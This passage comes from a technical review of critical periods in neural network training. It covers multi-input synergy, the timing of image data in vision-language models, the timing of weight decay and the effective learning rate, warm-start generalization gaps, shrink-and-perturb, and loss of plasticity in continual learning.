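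Unlike a blocked pathway, inactive units can make the student's predictions worse. When the labels are noisy, extra units help average out the noise, so a student with inactive units has a higher error. But noise also leaves some error that can train the inactive units, and above a certain noise level they eventually become active. Lee and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

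## Networks that must combine two inputs

In a linear network with two pathways, blocking one pathway early in training changes how much each pathway contributes to the output but not what the network predicts. In non-linear networks, a temporary deficit in one input can also lower accuracy, as Kleinman and colleagues showed in a 2022 paper using networks that received two views of the same scene. They argued that developers should therefore train models on images and text together from the start, instead of training separate models and joining them later.

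### Half a picture for each pathway

In one experiment, researchers cut each CIFAR-10 picture down the middle and fed the halves to separate pathways, each made of the early layers of a ResNet-18. The network added the two pathways' outputs and passed the sum through its remaining layers. For the first epochs, the right half was as blurry as in the original cataract experiment, while the left half stayed sharp. Both halves were then sharp for 180 epochs. Because the halves are equally informative on average, any lasting greater reliance on one side must come from the early blur.

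To find out which half each unit in the final representation used, the researchers held one half fixed and swapped in many different versions of the other. Let $V_A$ be the variance of a unit's output when only the right half changes, and $V_B$ the variance when only the left half changes. The unit's relative source variance is

$$\mathrm{RSV} = \frac{V_A - V_B}{V_A + V_B}$$

A unit with variances of 9 for the right half and 1 for the left has a value of $(9-1)/(9+1) = 0.8$, so it responds mostly to the right half. A value of 1 means it responds only to the right half, −1 only to the left, and 0 to both equally.

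Without a deficit, the values clustered around 0. After a long deficit they clustered around −1, so the units did not respond to the right half even though it had been sharp for 180 epochs. Accuracy fell much less, because the left half of a truck is usually enough to recognize it.

In a variant of the experiment, the researchers randomly hid each half in a tenth of the training examples to test how well the network classified from one half alone. After a long deficit, the network could not identify the class from the right half. Competition between the pathways doesn't fully explain this. In the linear model, the blocked pathway did not learn because the other had left no error to learn from. In this experiment, only the right pathway could reduce the error whenever the left half was hidden, but it still did not recover.

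Small updates may be part of the reason, as in the original blur experiment. The learning rate started at 0.075 and fell by 3% per epoch. A constant rate gave similar results, but it was only 0.0005, or 1/150 of the starting rate.

### Information that neither half carries alone

In a second experiment, both halves were always sharp, but at first they came from different pictures, which Kleinman and colleagues call a dissociation deficit. The label described the left picture half the time and the right picture otherwise, and the network had a separate output for each side. Each half was therefore useful by itself, but the network gained nothing by combining them. Later, both halves came from the same picture, and the network had to classify it using both together.

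After a long dissociation deficit, the units split into two groups, one with values near 1 and the other near −1, and almost none responded to both halves. Cells in the visual cortex of monkeys with a squint divide similarly. The split also appeared without weight decay or data augmentation. Accuracy again fell modestly, by less than with blur.

One-sided units matter more when the task depends on synergistic information, which the two inputs carry only in combination. In a random-dot stereogram, for example, each eye sees a meaningless field of dots, and a shape appears only when the brain compares the two. In the simplest case, the inputs are two random bits and the label is 1 if they differ, so predicting the label better than chance requires both bits.

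Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, use a formal definition. They split the information that two inputs $X_1$ and $X_2$ carry about an output $Y$ into a part that both inputs carry, a part unique to each, and the synergy

$$S = I(X_1, X_2; Y) - \min_{Q} I_Q(X_1, X_2; Y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, and $Q$ ranges over all probability distributions that preserve the relation between each input and the output. The minimum is the least information the pair could provide about $Y$, given what each input provides separately. For the two bits, the pair provides one bit and the minimum is zero, so the synergy is one bit.

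A network whose final units are all one-sided cannot use this information. The last layer only adds up the units' outputs, so its score has the form $g(A) + h(B)$. To detect whether two bits differ, the score must be positive for (0,1) and (1,0) and negative for (0,0) and (1,1). But

$$[g(0)+h(1)] + [g(1)+h(0)] = [g(0)+h(0)] + [g(1)+h(1)]$$

and a positive number cannot equal a negative one. One-sided units in an earlier layer would do no harm, since later layers could still combine them, but Kleinman and colleagues measured the units immediately before the classifier.

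Relative source variance can rule synergy out but can't show that it is present, because a unit that just adds the two inputs captures no synergy and still has a value near 0.

### Two frames from a video

Detecting motion requires combining information from at least two video frames. Kleinman and colleagues therefore trained a transformer on pairs of frames from Kinetics, a dataset of video clips showing 400 classes of human action. Normally both frames came from the same clip, but for 20 of the 120 training epochs they came from unrelated clips instead. The researchers varied when this deficit began, as in the sliding-window protocol, and early deficits reduced final accuracy by up to 20%.

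They attribute the large drop to lost synergy, since this network could not compensate by using each frame separately. That is plausible, but they did not measure synergy in these networks. Some of the damage may also have come from less reliable labels, since during the deficit the label described only one of the two clips.

An early deficit had little effect on the same transformer's final accuracy when the network first trained on a different task. If the inputs compete because either one can reduce the classification error, a task that requires information from both should protect the network. Kleinman and colleagues hid three quarters of the patches in the two frames and trained the network to fill them in from the patches still visible in either frame, which requires no labels. They trained it for 800 epochs, including 200 with unrelated frames, and then fine-tuned it to classify actions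 for 20 epochs.

However, the comparison is uneven. The reconstruction network trained on matching frames for 600 epochs, and the other network for 100. The reconstruction task also remained largely intact during the deficit, because the network could still restore a frame from that frame's own visible patches. Training another network to reconstruct each frame only from itself would show whether the cross-view part of the task protects the reconstruction network.

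The result is also in some tension with the proposed explanation. Even without a deficit, the units of the reconstruction network fell into two groups by relative source variance, and fine-tuning made their dependence on the two frames only slightly more even. If reconstruction worked by forcing each unit to encode both frames, we would expect a single group near 0.

### Joining vision and language models

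Developers often build a vision-language model by connecting a pretrained vision encoder, which turns an image into a list of features, to a language model trained only on text. Kleinman and colleagues liken this to the dissociation deficit, because each part learns without the other. They conclude that the combined model may fail to capture synergistic information, though in one passage they make this claim without the "may".

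The analogy is loose because widely used vision encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP had already trained on paired data, by matching images to captions. Recent measurements also contradict the stronger version of the claim. Xiu and colleagues estimated synergy in 26 vision-language models by comparing each model's answers with and without usable information from the image or the text. On two of their four question-answering benchmarks, models with more synergy were clearly more accurate (rank correlations of about 0.75). They also lost more accuracy when the researchers removed the image.

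Xiu and colleagues also retrained LLaVA-1.5, which joins a pretrained vision encoder to a pretrained language model. Synergy stayed low while they trained only the connector between the two, and rose markedly once they trained the language model as well. So separately pretrained parts can learn to combine information, although the experiment doesn't show whether training them together from the start would have produced more synergy.

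Joint training can work. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) found the two kinds of data complementary in networks trained on both from random weights.

It is hard to tell whether introducing images early in training works better than introducing them late, because a model that starts on images later usually also trains on fewer images, on more text, or at a different learning rate.

A technical report from the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes a comparison that held the total amounts of text and image data fixed. Runs that started on images later had them packed more densely into the remaining training:

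| Images begin after | Image share from then on | Visual reasoning | Reading text in images | Text knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of training | 10% | 43.8 | 65.7 | 45.5 |
| 50% of training | 20% | 40.7 | 64.1 | 43.9 |
| 80% of training | 50% | 39.0 | 61.5 | 43.1 |

The runs that started late scored lower on text knowledge as well as on visual tests, so their losses were not limited to combining inputs. Han, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, found a smaller difference in a 13.5-billion-parameter model. With equal image data, the model averaged 41.4 on visual understanding when images were present from the start and 40.7 when they were introduced after 60% of training. The late version was slightly better at reading text and charts.

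The density of the images may explain part of the pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) also fixed the amounts of text and captioned images. When the image training came later and was denser, their models were worse at predicting text but better at predicting captions. The caption result is the opposite of what would be expected if vision had a critical period. The advantage on captions shrank as the models grew, and scores on visual benchmarks showed no consistent trend.

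Text-only training can even help with vision. In *Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?*, Keh, Mercat and colleagues (2025) took copies of a language model from several points in its training and trained each on the same 28-billion-token mixture of text and captioned images. The longer a copy had trained on text, the better it performed on visual tasks, up to 80% of the way through text training. Performance dropped for the fully trained model, but by then the learning rate had fallen so low that the researchers had to raise it again. The drop could have come from this learning-rate schedule rather than from introducing images late.

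Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, likewise found that starting from a pretrained language model gave a head start. Models trained on images and text from random weights needed up to a trillion tokens to catch up on text and mixed documents, but fewer than 100 billion on captions. In a separate comparison, a network with its own vision encoder did about as well as one that processed images and text together from the first layer when both were trained from scratch, so keeping the inputs apart in the early layers is evidently not a problem in itself.

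Another experiment by Han and colleagues provides the closest parallel to the one-sided units. They trained language models on up to 800 billion tokens of text, then trained each on the same mixture of text and images. The longer the text-only phase, the weaker the activity in the layers reserved for images and the lower the attention to image tokens, an effect they call "vision laziness". This suggests that a model comes to rely on the input it learned first, although less attention to an image does not necessarily mean less synergy.

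A model whose parts were joined late can still improve with a suitable training task. *UMM-JEPA* (2026) trained a model built from a pretrained language model and a pretrained vision encoder to also predict hidden image features. Its average score on 16 visual benchmarks rose from 46.4 to 51.7, and its text scores rose too. The task resembles the reconstruction that protected the video network, but the improved model also trained on 10 billion more tokens of image-text data, so the task may not explain the entire gain.

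## When weight decay, data augmentation and learning rate matter

In the experiments so far, the early fault was in the data or in one of the inputs. Golatkar and colleagues asked whether timing also matters for regularization, which covers any addition to training that helps a network generalize instead of merely fitting its training images. They studied weight decay and data augmentation. Weight decay adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the loss, so that each update also shrinks every weight slightly:

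$$w \leftarrow (1-\alpha\lambda)\,w - \alpha \nabla L(w)$$

For data augmentation, they cropped and mirrored the pictures at random.

In the classical view, a regularizer works by changing which final solution is best. For a single weight with the loss $\tfrac{a}{2}(w-w^*)^2$, weight decay moves the minimum from $w^*$ to $\tfrac{a}{a+\lambda}w^*$. Gradient descent reaches the new minimum no matter when the decay begins, and returns to $w^*$ if the decay stops. Therefore, only the regularizer active at the end of training should matter. A weight with zero curvature, which can occur in linear regression, is an exception because decay shrinks it and the data provide no gradient to restore it.

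### Stopping early and starting late

Golatkar and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and the All-CNN on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. They varied the timing of one regularizer and left the other on throughout.

Test error stayed near 5% when either regularizer was stopped after about 100 epochs, although the network spent the second half of training without it. When weight decay began at epoch 50, test error rose to 7%, no better than with no weight decay at all. Applying weight decay for the first 100 epochs therefore worked better than applying it for the last 150, which is the opposite of what the classical view predicts. The results were similar on CIFAR-100 and in networks without batch normalization.

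Golatkar and colleagues treat the missing regularizer as a deficit. This stretches the term, since the data are intact, but it allows them to use the sliding-window protocol. They applied weight decay for only 50 epochs, starting at different times, and compared ResNet-18's accuracy with that of a network that never had it. The last column below is the sum of $\alpha\lambda$ over the window, which follows from their learning-rate schedule:

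| Weight decay active | Gain in test accuracy | Total shrinkage, relative to the first window |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs 0–50 | 1.92 points | 100% |
| Epochs 25–75 | 1.39 points | 47% |
| Epochs 50–100 | 0.24 points | 22% |

Applying weight decay only during the first window gave nearly the full benefit. This network ended with larger weights than the one in the second row, so small final weights cannot explain the benefit.

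The last column shows a problem with the comparison. The learning rate multiplies the weight decay and fell by 3% per epoch, so later windows also applied weaker decay. Golatkar and colleagues obtained similar results with a rate that stayed at 0.1 for 60 epochs and then dropped tenfold, but a network whose weight decay starts at epoch 50 still gets only ten epochs at the full rate. A constant rate would have separated the effect of timing from the effect of strength. They tried a constant rate of 0.001, but test error was almost twice as high as usual and they considered the result inconclusive.

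Augmentation did not show the same pattern. Applying it for only 50 epochs helped about equally at any point in training, but in networks without batch normalization it helped most in the middle. The evidence for a critical period is much stronger for weight decay than for augmentation. Stopping augmentation at epoch 100 may be harmless because 100 epochs of it are enough.

### Smaller weights, larger steps

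Weight decay helps networks with batch normalization even though their predictions don't depend on the scale of the weights. The usual explanation is that smaller weights raise the effective learning rate, $\alpha/\|w\|^2$. Halving the weights of a normalized layer doubles the gradient, and so doubles the size of each step. Since the weight vector is also half as long, each update turns it about four times as far.

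In the weight decay experiments, final test accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with the average effective learning rate over the first 100 epochs and 0.85 with the average over the last 100. The results for different weight decay windows also suggest that the early rate matters more. Weight decay from epoch 0 to 50 produced the highest accuracy, even though it left the network with a lower effective rate for most of training than the later windows did.

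The two main explanations for why large early steps might help are based on curvature and on the order in which a network learns.

The loss surface usually becomes more sharply curved early in training. *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks* (Jastrzębski, Szymczak et al., 2020) argues that the curvature rises until the steps become unstable, at what it calls the break-even point. In the simplest case, this happens when the maximum curvature reaches $2/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. With a larger learning rate, training reaches this point at a lower curvature and then stays in flatter regions. In a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the maximum curvature peaked at 26 with a learning rate of 0.1 and at 211 with a rate of 0.01, close to the theoretical limits of 20 and 200. The gradients also varied less between batches at the higher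 rate. Lower curvature and less variable gradients help optimization, but the paper leaves their effect on generalization to future work.

To study the order of learning, Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, marked most CIFAR-10 images with a small patch that identified the class. About 64% of the training images had both an object and a patch, 16% only a patch, and 20% only an object. With a small learning rate, the network learned the patches almost immediately. With a large one, it did not learn them until the rate dropped at epoch 30.

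The small-rate network then classified only 70% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with about 83% for one trained without patches. Once the network can predict the label from the patch, images that contain both an object and a patch produce little error, so it has to learn about objects mostly from the 20% of images without a patch. The pathways in the two-pathway model compete in the same way. Li and colleagues prove a version of this result for a two-layer network.

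They attribute the benefit of large learning rates to noise. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, adding random noise inside a network trained with a small learning rate, and reducing that noise during training, raised accuracy by 4.7 points. However, their small-rate networks kept a small rate throughout, so the comparison can't establish that introducing a large rate later would have been too late. It shows only that starting with a large rate helps.

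### The dispute over early Fisher information

Golatkar and colleagues found that weight decay raised the early peak in the trace of the Fisher information matrix, and that networks with higher peaks were more accurate. This is the opposite of what we would expect if large early steps help by keeping curvature low. Across their ResNet-18 networks, the correlation with test accuracy was 0.92 for the peak and 0.29 for the final value of the trace. The latter was not statistically significant.

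Jastrzębski and colleagues, who introduced the term "catastrophic Fisher explosion", reported the opposite relationship. They varied the learning rate and batch size rather than weight decay, and measured the trace of the Fisher information matrix between epochs 2 and 7. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a higher early trace went with lower test accuracy. When the learning rate was 10 to 30 times too small, the trace rose sharply and accuracy fell by as much as nine points.

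Penalizing the trace could more than make up for this loss. VGG-11, an 11-layer convolutional network, reached 45.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100 at the best learning rate, 36.9% at a rate that was too small, and 49.9% at that small rate with the penalty. The penalty had to begin early to close the gap, although a delay of a few epochs sometimes helped. The penalty also reduced memorization. With a quarter of the CIFAR-100 labels wrong, it raised VGG-11's test accuracy from 41.7% to 60.2%.

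In another experiment, researchers trained one network for 20 epochs with strong regularization and another with weak regularization. They then made eight copies of each and continued training all of them with weak regularization. The copies of the strongly regularized network ended in flatter regions of the loss surface than the copies of the other network, so the early difference in regularization had a lasting effect.

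The similar results with random labels leave the role of Fisher information itself uncertain, even though an intervention is normally better evidence than a correlation. Golatkar and colleagues' correlation could arise because weight decay changes both the trace and the accuracy, even if neither affects the other.

The scale of the weights may reconcile the two findings. In a normalized network, smaller weights raise the trace and the effective learning rate by the same factor. Weight decay would therefore raise both by shrinking the weights, and a high peak in the trace would be a sign of large effective steps. A small learning rate raises the trace by letting training enter more sharply curved regions before its steps become unstable, so a high trace is then a sign of small steps. Both sets of results would then link large effective steps early in training to better generalization.

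Multiplying the trace by the squared size of the weights would remove the effect of scale and help test this explanation. The test would be incomplete, because some networks in the Fisher-explosion experiments had no batch normalization. Golatkar and colleagues suggest instead that curvature can be too low as well as too high. This is compatible with both results, but it can't be used to make a clear prediction without knowing the best value. The blur experiments, in which the damaged networks had a high trace, don't decide between these explanations. *Early Period of Training Impacts Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) also describes the relationship as unclear when the test data differ in kind from the training data.

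### Deciding when to stop

If a regularizer matters mainly early in training, a compute-heavy one could be stopped early. Fukase and colleagues tested this with a form of augmentation that uses three randomly altered copies of every picture per epoch, which roughly triples training time. They trained a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, repeating the run to try every possible epoch for switching from three copies to one. Switching at epoch 24 gave nearly the same accuracy as using three copies throughout. Switching later improved accuracy slightly, but only when the switch came at about epoch 60 or after.

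Running 200 versions to find the stopping point would not save time, so Fukase and colleagues' method estimates it during a single run from the rotation of the weight vector. The method rescales the rotation (measured by cosine distance) and the number of epochs by their maximum values, fits a straight line to each stretch of five epochs, and stops the extra augmentation when the slope falls below 45 degrees. This rule also gave epoch 24, but the agreement is weaker evidence for the method because they chose the angle after looking at initial experiments.

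They then applied the rule to a 50-layer ResNet on five datasets:

| Dataset | Change in accuracy | Training time saved |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.32 points | 49% |
| CIFAR-100 | −2.36 points | 49% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | +1.02 points | 66% |
| Tiny ImageNet | −0.20 points | 60% |
| ImageNet30 | +0.34 points | 62% |

For some networks, the estimated carbon emissions and financial cost also fell by nearly 60%. But the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-100 is not negligible, especially since using three copies had raised the 32-layer network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only about one point.

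The experiment also does not cleanly test when augmentation matters, because the ordinary random crops and flips continued to the end. Using three copies triples the number of updates per epoch, so the method may partly detect when additional training stops helping. Late epochs also mattered. When Fukase and colleagues cut the data to 1% after the supposed critical period, restoring the full augmented set for only the last epoch raised accuracy by up to 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 on CIFAR-100.

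### Weight decay in language models

Developers often train large language models on each piece of text only once, so preventing memorization matters less. Weight decay still affects how well the models train, and it seems to do so mostly through the effective learning rate. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models with different learning rates and weight norms but the same ratio $\alpha/\|W\|$. The norm is not squared here because optimizers such as AdamW take steps whose size barely depends on the scale of the gradient.

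In 26 comparisons, the loss curves of matched models differed by less than 0.005 on average throughout training, whereas changing only the random seed in one typical setup produced differences of more than 0.01. Removing weight decay changed the loss curve considerably, but adjusting the learning rate to restore the original ratio brought the curve back. The effective learning rate can therefore matter even in transformers, whose outputs are not exactly invariant to the scale of their weights. This weakens an argument by Golatkar and colleagues, who inferred from their results without batch normalization that the effective rate could not be the whole explanation.

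Whether the timing of weight decay matters in language models is the subject of Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*. Their experiments avoid the main problem with the earlier windows. The learning rate stayed constant for the first 90% of training, so early and late windows of the same length shrank the weights by the same factor. They used Muon, an optimizer that keeps the size of its updates roughly constant. The table gives the final loss on held-out text, where lower is better:

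| Model size (parameters) | No weight decay | Best constant weight decay | Weight decay in first 10% only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 162 million | 3.386 | 3.377 | 3.371 |
| 405 million | 3.054 | 3.046 | 3.029 |
| 1.4 billion | 2.675 | 2.674 | 2.651 |
| 3.4 billion | 2.483 | 2.484 | 2.472 |

At the three smaller sizes, an equally long window of weight decay that began 60% of the way through training made the final loss worse than no weight decay at all. Since the total shrinkage was the same, this is better evidence for an effect of timing than the image experiments provide. In one comparison with the smallest model, though, a window that began 20% of the way through training lowered the loss more than one that began at the very start (0.024 versus 0.018).

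The benefit can take a long time to appear. In one run with the 1.4-billion-parameter model, weight decay was active for the first 44% of training. When it stopped, the loss was 0.26 higher than without weight decay. The model caught up only after 73% of training and finished with a loss 0.0275 lower, which means it gave the correct next token about 3% more probability on average.

The delay comes from the size of the weights. At the end of the decay phase they were 12–16% as large as in the model without weight decay, and at the end of training they were 60–66% as large. The smaller weights made each update larger relative to the weights long after the decay had stopped. To test whether these larger relative steps caused the improvement, Arefin and colleagues held the weights of a small model at a fixed size and made it take relative steps of the size they had recorded in the earlier run.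 This reproduced the benefit. Most of the benefit remained when they used ordinary steps during the original decay window and the larger ones only afterwards.

Early weight decay therefore has most of its effect later in training, through the size of the weights it leaves. This differs from the idea that a network must learn something during a brief early period or miss its chance. It also explains why temporarily raising the learning rate at the start made the final loss worse in all three tests. The higher rate enlarged the weights, which made later steps smaller relative to them.

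Weight decay in the late window hurt, so larger steps don't help at every stage. Arefin and colleagues don't explain the harm, but Liu and colleagues offer a plausible account. Large steps speed up learning but also add noise to the weights, which hides some of the progress until the steps become smaller. Late weight decay may add noise without leaving enough time for it to fade. In line with this, Liu and colleagues got a lower final loss than with ordinary weight decay by keeping the weights small early in training and letting them grow quickly near the end.

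Early weight decay does not always help. In Arefin and colleagues' experiments with AdamW, it helped the 162-million-parameter model but not the 405-million one, though they ran most configurations only once. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) reports a case where weight decay at the start of training was useless. Its transformers trained for 20,000 steps on a task that they could either memorize or learn to reason about, and were tested on examples unlike the training data. Weight decay throughout training gave 91% accuracy, while weight decay during only the first 5,000 steps gave 15%, the same as none. Windows of the same length that began anywhere from step 2,500 to step 12,500 did about as well as weight decay throughout. Every window had the same total amount of regularization, so timing mattered, but the sensitive period came after the start of training.

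These comparisons measure a model's performance at the end of a single round of training. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) instead measured how well models learned new tasks afterwards. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different strengths of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on tasks such as mathematical and medical reasoning. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, a weight decay coefficient of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss of the values they tried, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning. They varied the strength of weight decay but not its timing, so applying it only early in training might not provide the same benefit.

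## Why continuing from a trained network generalizes worse

When new data arrive, updating a network takes the least computation if training continues from its existing weights, as in fine-tuning. But Ash and Adams's warm-start experiments showed that these weights can be a worse starting point than random ones, even when all the data come from the same source. This is surprising because weights trained on similar data should already be close to a good solution.

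The gap between a warm start from half the data and a fresh start from random weights varied with the dataset and the optimizer. These are ResNet-18's accuracies on held-out images:

| Dataset and optimizer | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, gradient descent | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-100, Adam | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| House numbers, gradient descent | 89.4% | 87.5% |
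| House numbers, Adam | 93.6% | 93.5% |

The warm-started networks did learn from the extra data. With Adam on CIFAR-10, their accuracy rose from 70.5% after training on the first half of the data to 74.4% after training on all of it, but a network trained from scratch on the full set did better. Warm-starting logistic regression lowered its accuracy by less than one point on every dataset.

These accuracies are low for CIFAR-10, where ResNet-18 can reach about 95%. Ash and Adams used no data augmentation, kept the learning rate constant at 0.001, and held back a third of the images for testing. This setup allows a clean comparison, but it doesn't show how large the gap is in ordinary practice.

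### Harm within a few epochs

Ending the first phase early did not avoid the damage in two studies. Ash and Adams saved a network every five epochs while training it on half the data, then trained each copy on the full set. Even a few epochs on the half set lowered the final accuracy. Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *A study on the plasticity of neural networks*, found a gap after five to ten epochs with Adam, before the network had fitted all of its training images. The gap also grew when they added the data in more stages, and wider or deeper networks did not remove it.

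During the second phase, the new images produced much larger gradients than the old ones. The network already classified the old images correctly, so there was little error left to learn from them. A network trained from scratch has no such imbalance, because all the images are new to it.

Ash and Adams searched for training settings that would close the gap, combining four batch sizes with three learning rates in each phase. Some warm-started networks matched a fresh start, but they took about as long to train. Their final weights had little correlation with the weights they started from, so the second phase had apparently erased most of the first phase's training. Weight decay did not close the gap. At the strongest setting, accuracy was 72.7% from a fresh start and 63.9% from a warm start, though both figures varied a lot between runs.

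This is consistent with the common experience that pretraining helps. When Ash and Adams pretrained on one dataset and continued on another, the warm start often helped if the second dataset was small. As they used more of the second dataset, a fresh start frequently did better. Pretraining supplies information that a small dataset lacks, and this advantage shrinks as the dataset grows.

### Shrink and perturb

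Ash and Adams proposed a remedy called shrink and perturb, which changes the weights once whenever new data arrive:

1. Multiply every weight by a factor below one, such as 0.6.
2. Add a little random noise. In practice, this means initializing a new network at random, scaling its weights down, for example to 1% of their size, and adding them to the old ones.
3. Continue training on the old and new data together.

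*When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) writes the first two steps as

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \lambda\,\theta + \gamma\,\theta_{\text{init}}$$

where $\theta$ holds the old weights and $\theta_{\text{init}}$ the random ones. Setting $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$ gives a warm start, and the reverse gives a fresh start. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, an old weight of 0.50 and a random weight of −0.08 combine to give 0.2992.

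Cutting every weight by 40% largely preserves the network's predictions. Many networks use the ReLU function between layers, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so multiplying its inputs by 0.6 also multiplies its outputs by 0.6. In a three-layer network without normalization or constant terms, shrinking the weights therefore multiplies every class score by $0.6^3 = 0.216$, and the same class still has the highest score.

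What changes is the network's confidence. Suppose its scores for a picture of a cat are 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for ship:

| | Cat | Dog | Ship | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before shrinking | 94.7% | 4.7% | 0.6% | 0.05 |
| After shrinking | 53.7% | 28.1% | 18.2% | 0.62 |

The prediction is still "cat", but the loss is more than ten times as large, so the picture again produces a substantial gradient. The argument is only approximate for real networks because they usually have normalization or constant terms. Ash and Adams nevertheless found that a ResNet kept its accuracy unless the shrinking was extreme.

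The method was tested on a ResNet that received 1,000 more CIFAR-10 images in each round. With plain warm starts, training was fast, but accuracy fell further behind that of a fresh start as the data accumulated. Multiplying the weights by 0.6 before each round matched the accuracy of a fresh start and still saved time. Adding noise without shrinking the weights worked less well. In a two-phase test, the largest amount of noise raised accuracy from 50.8% to 54.4%, but training took 165 minutes. A fresh start reached 55.2% in 34 minutes.

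Ash and Adams attribute the benefit of shrinking the weights to balancing the gradients from old and new images. But shrinking only the last layer, which also lowers the network's confidence, did not close the generalization gap. Another possible reason is that shrinking makes later steps larger relative to the weights. In a normalized layer, multiplying the weights by 0.6 multiplies the effective learning rate by about 1.7 with Adam and 2.8 with plain gradient descent.

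### Later methods and a stronger baseline

Shrink and perturb shrinks every weight by the same proportion, including weights that encode useful features. *DASH* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2024) instead shrinks each unit's incoming weights by a different amount. It computes the direction in which gradient descent would now move those weights. If the weights already point that way, it shrinks them only slightly. Otherwise it shrinks them a lot, down to a preset minimum, which was 5% to 30% of their size in most of the image experiments. The reasoning is that useful features recur in new images, so gradient descent continues to reinforce them, while incidental details of old images do not recur.

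Shin and colleagues split each dataset into fifty parts and added one part per round. They first trained without augmentation, weight decay or a schedule, then repeated the experiment with all three. The table gives the final test accuracy of ResNet-18:

| | CIFAR-10, plain | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-100, plain | CIFAR-100, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh start | 67.32% | 94.73% | 35.52% | 75.98% |
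| Warm start | 63.53% | 94.35% | 25.12% | 74.10% |
| Shrink and perturb | 81.25% | 94.15% | 50.08% | 72.96% |
| DASH | 84.08% | 94.25% | 57.99% | 74.84% |

With standard training, the warm-start gap nearly vanished on CIFAR-10 and fell from ten points to two on CIFAR-100. Shrink and perturb was then slightly worse than a warm start with no remedy. The researchers had tuned the standard settings for fresh starts, which puts the remedies at some disadvantage. Even so, the large gains in the plain columns seem to come mostly from a weak baseline, since every method did much better with standard training. The standard schedule also reset the learning rate to 0.1 at the start of each round, and Pawlak, who treats a warm start as a deficit, found that such a reset closes the gap.

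Other successors look for a better compromise between keeping and erasing what the network has learned. Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, replace each weight matrix $W$ with

$$\widetilde{W} = W\,(W^\top W)^{-1/2}$$

A weight matrix stretches its input by different factors in different directions. The formula gives the closest matrix to $W$ that stretches every direction equally, so factors of 3, 1 and 0.1 all become 1. Han and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this limits the curvature of the loss and keeps units active and features diverse. They report better results than earlier resetting methods on image, text and control tasks, with less than 1% extra training time.

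*Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2024) avoids random resets. One network trains normally while a second keeps a running average of its weights, and the first periodically restarts from that average. This preserved generalization without the sudden drop in performance that usually follows a reset.

### Failing to fit and failing to generalize

Researchers use "loss of plasticity" both when a network can no longer fit new training data and when it fits the data but generalizes less well than a fresh network would. The warm-start gap is the second kind of failure. Berariu and colleagues add a third sense, in which the network eventually learns the new task just as well but needs more data or time.

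*Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) covers the main failures with one definition. It measures the plasticity gap of a network with weights $\theta$ on a task $\tau$ as

$$\Delta_\tau(\theta) = L_\tau(f_\theta) - L^{*}_{\mathcal{F},\tau}$$

Here $L_\tau(f_\theta)$ is the network's average loss over all examples the task could present, including unseen ones. $L^{*}_{\mathcal{F},\tau}$ is the lowest loss any setting of the weights could achieve, so a small network's limits don't count as lost plasticity.

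No one can calculate that minimum for a deep network on real images, so researchers compare the network with a fresh one, as *AltNet* (2025) does. The result then depends on how well the fresh network trains. In Shin and colleagues' plain CIFAR-10 experiment, the fresh start was 17 points below the best method, so it was a poor guide to what the network could achieve.

Lee and colleagues tested whether methods that help networks fit new data also help them generalize. They trained networks first on a tenth of the data with half of the labels randomized, then on all the data with correct labels. Methods that help with fitting, such as reviving inactive units, sped up training but did not improve test accuracy, because the networks could already fit the second dataset almost perfectly. Weight decay and augmentation did improve test accuracy, and shrink and perturb was the most effective single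 method.

### Thousands of tasks in a row

A failure to fit the training data usually takes longer to appear. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long sequence of ImageNet tasks, each to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder on average, so falling accuracy would mean the networks were learning less well. Networks reached up to 88% test accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear classifier or worse, at every learning rate tested.

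A second experiment used CIFAR-100 and a standard training recipe with augmentation, weight decay and a learning-rate schedule. The network started with five classes and gained five more at a time, while keeping access to the old images. Continuing from the existing weights worked better than retraining from scratch at first, but worse after about 40 classes. By 100 classes, its accuracy was 5% lower. So a good recipe does not always prevent warm starts from reducing accuracy, particularly when each round introduces new classes rather than more examples of the old ones.

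The continually trained networks had accumulated inactive units, and the remaining units' outputs had become less diverse. Dohare and colleagues addressed this with continual backpropagation, which resets a tiny fraction of the least-used units at each step. On CIFAR-100, it eliminated the loss of plasticity, while shrink and perturb only reduced it.

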